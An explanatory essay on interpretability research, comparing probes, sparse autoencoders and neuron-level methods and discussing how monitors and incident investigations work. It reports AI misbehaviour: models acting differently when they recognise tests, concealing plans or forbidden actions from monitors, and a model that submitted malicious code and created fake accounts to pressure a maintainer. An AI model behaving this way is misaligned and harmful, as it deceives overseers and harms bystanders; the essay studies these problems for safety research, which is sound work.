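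Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* uses Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its main example. In Anthropic's alignment tests the model misbehaved 0 per cent of the time, largely because it recognised the tests and chose the most ethical action. The researchers compared the activations for a prompt like "you're in a test" with those for one like "you are talking to a real user". When they subtracted the difference while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8 per cent. This showed that the original result was misleading, even though nobody had a full account of how Sonnet recognised tests.

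However, unless the vector removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested, the figure of 8 per cent doesn't show how the model behaves without that suspicion. The figure could have been the same if the vector simply made the model behave badly. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. The result also depends on which vector the researchers choose, because several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't lead it to blackmail anyone. Researchers should choose a vector for how well it suppresses awareness of the test, since choosing one for how much misbehaviour it produces would decide the result in advance. So even in this example, researchers have to believe a causal claim, that the vector removed the model's suspicion, although this is a much smaller claim than a complete account of the model.

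### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Disappointing results with sparse autoencoders were a major reason the team changed its mind. In early 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoders help to detect users who want to do harm. An ordinary linear probe can use every activation in a layer, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training data. They reasoned that a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less prone to this and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

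The researchers trained detectors on activations from Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, and some of the harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but only asked the model to count the words in it. The hardest test used another 3,850 prompts, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that were absent from the training data, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals.

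Ordinary probes detected harmful intent nearly perfectly, even on unfamiliar prompts. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 features could, and they also worked on new prompts of the familiar kind, but they did distinctly worse than the probes on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues suspected that the autoencoder had been trained on the wrong text, so they trained it further on chat conversations, which closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations than on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent.

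Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar result across many datasets. Sparse autoencoders sometimes performed best on a single dataset, but adding them to a combination of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall that promising results repeatedly misled them at first, and that the advantage disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong alternative.

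These results are a good reason not to build a monitor from autoencoder features when an ordinary probe will do. They are weaker evidence about what is inside the model, because the scores don't distinguish between two possibilities. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the autoencoder could be working properly while the probe combines many other concepts. Or the concept may exist and the autoencoder may have missed it.

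Autoencoders did better when the researchers didn't know what to look for. In the same project, Smith and colleagues used the features to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They removed these differences, which probably helped the ordinary probes, since a probe might otherwise have learned to detect brackets. Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws in their own data with simpler methods, so the autoencoder may not have been necessary. Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, concludes that autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but do worse than probes and steering vectors when the researcher already has a concept in mind.

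### When a good score misleads

A method can be useful without showing anything about what a network has learned. A probe on a network with random weights might well detect many burglars' questions from the words alone. The hardware shop could use it as a monitor, but its success would not be evidence that the chat model recognises danger. Comparisons with random networks, like those described earlier, therefore matter when judging what a network has learned, but hardly at all when judging whether a method is useful.

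Image models provide a similar case. According to a 2023 essay on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, they reliably contain detectors for dogs' heads. The layer just before those detectors contains detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which a linear probe can combine to predict accurately whether a picture shows a dog's head. The probe's user might conclude that this earlier layer contains a dog-head detector, when it contains only the parts from which the next layer builds one. The mistake does not matter for sorting pictures, but someone who removed the supposed detector to make the model ignore dogs might also make it worse at recognising cats' fur.

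A method that works on the test task may also fail in the cases researchers care about. Google DeepMind acknowledges this by citing Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less informative once people aim at it. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score very well on a set of clumsy lies and miss every strategic one. The team recommends repeatedly asking how the task might differ from the real goal, and changing the task when it does. This is sensible advice, but a researcher can follow it only with some idea of how a strategic lie would differ from a clumsy one inside the model.

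Something like this may already have happened with "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge and then check that it fails questions about it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that were supposed to have forgotten facts useful for cyberattacks, and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A low score is enough for a developer who only wants the model to fail the questions, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is gone and can't be recovered.

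*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that judging interpretability by scores on proxy tasks will gradually drive out research aimed at understanding. Interpretability methods take more resources than methods that ignore a model's internals but have to beat them on the same tasks, so the work that survives is the work that scores best, whether or not it explains the model. This pressure is real, but a proxy task can also test understanding. Google DeepMind's examples include finding a goal that other researchers secretly trained into a model, and finding the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively. A researcher who correctly predicts that change has learned something about why the model acted deceptively.

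### The case for complete understanding

A few days after Google DeepMind announced its change of direction, Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, argued for keeping the original goal. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) gives two main reasons.

The first justification is that a detailed account can settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether a model is scheming. Gao compares this to fixing a computer program. A programmer can add commands that print out a few values and slowly piece together a picture that may be wrong. If she uses a debugger, which lets her inspect the program as it runs, she may discover at once that several of her assumptions were false.

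The second reason is that future models will probably be very different from current ones. People who know why a safety measure works can say which changes would break it. Gao contrasts them with someone who fixes broken software by switching settings on and off until it runs again, and who can't predict when it will next fail.

This argument works only if the mechanism itself carries over from one model to the next, and the evidence for that is mixed. Induction heads occur in many models, but Pythia and GPT-2 seem to predict the right name at the end of a sentence in different ways, and the best account of group multiplication held for some small networks but failed for others trained on the same task. An engineer with a complete account of today's model would therefore know what to look for in the next one, but would still have to check whether it was there. Google DeepMind's team argues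 that when researchers study a model far removed from future ones, most of their findings about it won't be directly useful, but they will have learned which methods work.

Gao also points to recent progress. In 2022 researchers found a circuit for the name task with more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit contained at least 1,536 channels, and the researchers didn't try to explain the MLPs. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because the team trained new models to have simple circuits, whereas the earlier researchers had to explain an existing model, but guesses that the technique will extend to existing models.

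He also acknowledges that every current method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers have devised. One strict test replaces a network's activations with values predicted from the explanation and checks that the network performs as well as before. Researchers therefore make progress by passing weaker tests, and anyone who requires an account to pass the strongest ones before believing it cannot yet believe any.

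One commenter on Gao's essay thinks this will never change. The commenter argues that answering even one question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model would overturn the answer, which takes all of the model's detail. If a researcher settles for answers that are merely more reliable, the commenter sees little reason to call her approach ambitious instead of pragmatic. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but thinks it is worth pursuing because success would be very valuable. The two may not disagree much about what to do next, since the commenter also wants some researchers to keep trying.

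### Neurons that may already be legible

A new argument for complete understanding appeared in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on studying neurons directly because they misread their early evidence. He works at the AI company Goodfire and helped produce some of that evidence.

The best-known example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers took it as a sign that superposition had packed two unrelated things into one neuron. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports Cammarata's new explanation that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. He also attributes the near absence of neurons that seemed interpretable in the model's last layer to faults in its design. When he retrained the model with ordinary design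 improvements, keeping its size and data the same, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata calls each sign a "pole". From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He thinks many neurons that seem to do several things started with one job and expanded into related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

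In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The rise to 90 per cent partly reflects better tools and newer models. It may also reflect a broader idea of what counts as one job, since a researcher who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" might well have called them unrelated. Cammarata says the figure depends on such choices and on how many weak activations researchers count. He presents it as a rough guide and the whole essay as a working hypothesis.

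If he is right, one doubt about taking accounts literally disappears, because nobody has to ask whether neurons exist. Two autoencoders can divide the same activations into different features, but two researchers who study neurons are studying the same parts. They could still disagree about what a neuron does, and an accurate description of every neuron wouldn't explain how thousands of them together produce a refusal.

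According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, another critic, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be roughly right, because Cammarata counts neurons whose main function someone can name, while Hilton estimates how much of the whole computation anyone understands.

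In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay. They argue that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. To test for sparsity, they kept only the most active neurons for each token and set the rest to zero. When they kept 320 of 4,096 neurons (7.8 per cent) in one Qwen model, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent.

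That figure came from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the blogger inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. In all four families of standard models, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the largest Gemma 3 model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest, so a person trying to follow how it chose one word would have much more to read. The test also doesn't measure whether the remaining neurons are easy to understand, which is the more important part of Cammarata's claim.

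Another blogger, testingthewaters (2026), praises the research in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but says the field's original purpose was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description of a neuron that fits ordinary text might be wrong in those situations. For example, an engineer could check a "burglary" neuron against a million web pages without learning what it does during a jailbreak.

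Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks, as Google DeepMind recommends. They chose neurons by looking at what activates them and what they add to the model's output. The neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods did, and the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. These results resemble Nanda's verdict on autoencoders, except that neurons did well at steering and needed no further training.

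### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down into understandable parts and describe how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that the team now prioritises research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, mainly because Anthropic increasingly needs to understand misbehaviour, catch it as it happens, and anticipate how training will affect future models.

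One reason to rely on accounts that may not be literally true is that monitoring models by reading what they write may become harder. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models leave more of their thinking unwritten, monitors will have to inspect their activations. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the public will want to know why. Lindsey writes that investigating such incidents often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

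These are good reasons to work on interpretability, but they don't show that anyone should trust its results. Lindsey acknowledges that describing a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, but reports more success with translating activations into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

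### What a monitor has to get right

An engineer can judge a monitor almost entirely by its errors. If it flags the right conversations in a representative sample, she can use it without believing that the activations it reads represent danger. The ordinary probes in Smith and colleagues' experiment proved useful by this standard, and nobody had to decide whether Gemma has a concept of harmful intent.

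She needs to believe more if she relies on several imperfect monitors together. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda in 2025, summarises the hope as picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time, with other techniques to fill the gaps. On a simple reading, the chance of picking up any given concept at a given moment is $0.9\times0.9=0.81$, so a monitor of this kind would miss 19 per cent of dangerous conversations. Suppose that a second monitor reads the model's written reasoning and misses 10 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, the share that both miss is

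$$0.19\times0.10=0.019,$$

or about 2 per cent. If the first monitor also misses every conversation that the second one misses, the share is 10 per cent, and the first monitor has added nothing. The engineer can measure this overlap on dangerous conversations she already knows about. For a model that has learned to conceal its plans, she has no such sample, and has to judge whether whatever hides a plan from one monitor would also hide it from the other. That is a question about mechanisms.

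A monitor's error rate can also change through use. A second commenter on Gao's essay warns that if developers train a model until a monitor stops flagging problems, they encourage the model to hide what the monitor detects. Using the monitor only to compare finished versions of the model is safer, though repeatedly choosing the version with the fewest alarms could have the same effect more slowly. The commenter expects deeper understanding to hold up better, because developers who know what caused a problem can correct the cause instead of stopping the alarms.

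### What an investigation claims

A low average error can't show that an investigator's claim about what happened is true. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

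Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), written in August while a fuller analysis was under way, discusses this incident and three others. Anthropic wrote that it believed the incidents reflected, besides security failures, two problems with the models: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In its October assessment of the institute's incident, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

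Dishonesty, willingness to do harm for a task, and motivated reasoning are descriptions that require different amounts of belief about a model's internals. Fake accounts deceive people whatever happened inside the model, so a reader can accept "dishonesty" as a description of the conduct alone. Willingness to do harm is nearly as easy to establish, if the model could tell that its actions were harmful. "Motivated reasoning" means that the model reached a conclusion because it suited the model's goal, which is a claim about causes. The model's written reasoning may contain a suspiciously convenient argument, but an honest mistake could have produced the same words. To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to change the goal, or suppress the model's internal representation of it, and see whether the model still reached that conclusion.

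When the institute replayed the scenario, it tested a different explanation, that the model attacked because it assumed the maintainer was part of the exercise. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This counts against the explanation unless the model disbelieved what it was told. An investigator might look for disbelief in the activations with a natural language autoencoder, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that its training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations.

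Replays also can't fully settle what caused the original attack. The engineer could rerun last Tuesday's conversation exactly, but nobody can reproduce every reply that a model acting on the live internet gets from websites and people. An investigator has to run the scenario many times and compare rates. Suppose the model attacks in 80 of 100 replays, and in 60 of 100 when she suppresses a feature that seems to represent its goal. Those rates alone don't establish the probability that the original attack would not have happened without that feature.

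Imagine the same 100 situations with and without the feature. At least 20 of the 80 attacks must disappear when she suppresses it, since only 60 remain. At most 40 can disappear, since only 40 of the situations are free of attacks afterwards. The probability therefore lies between

$$\frac{20}{80}=25\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{40}{80}=50\%.$$

More replays would make the two rates more precise but not close this gap. If she knew that suppressing the feature never causes an attack, the answer would be exactly 25 per cent. To know that, she would need a true account of how the feature affects the model's decision, at least in situations like this one.
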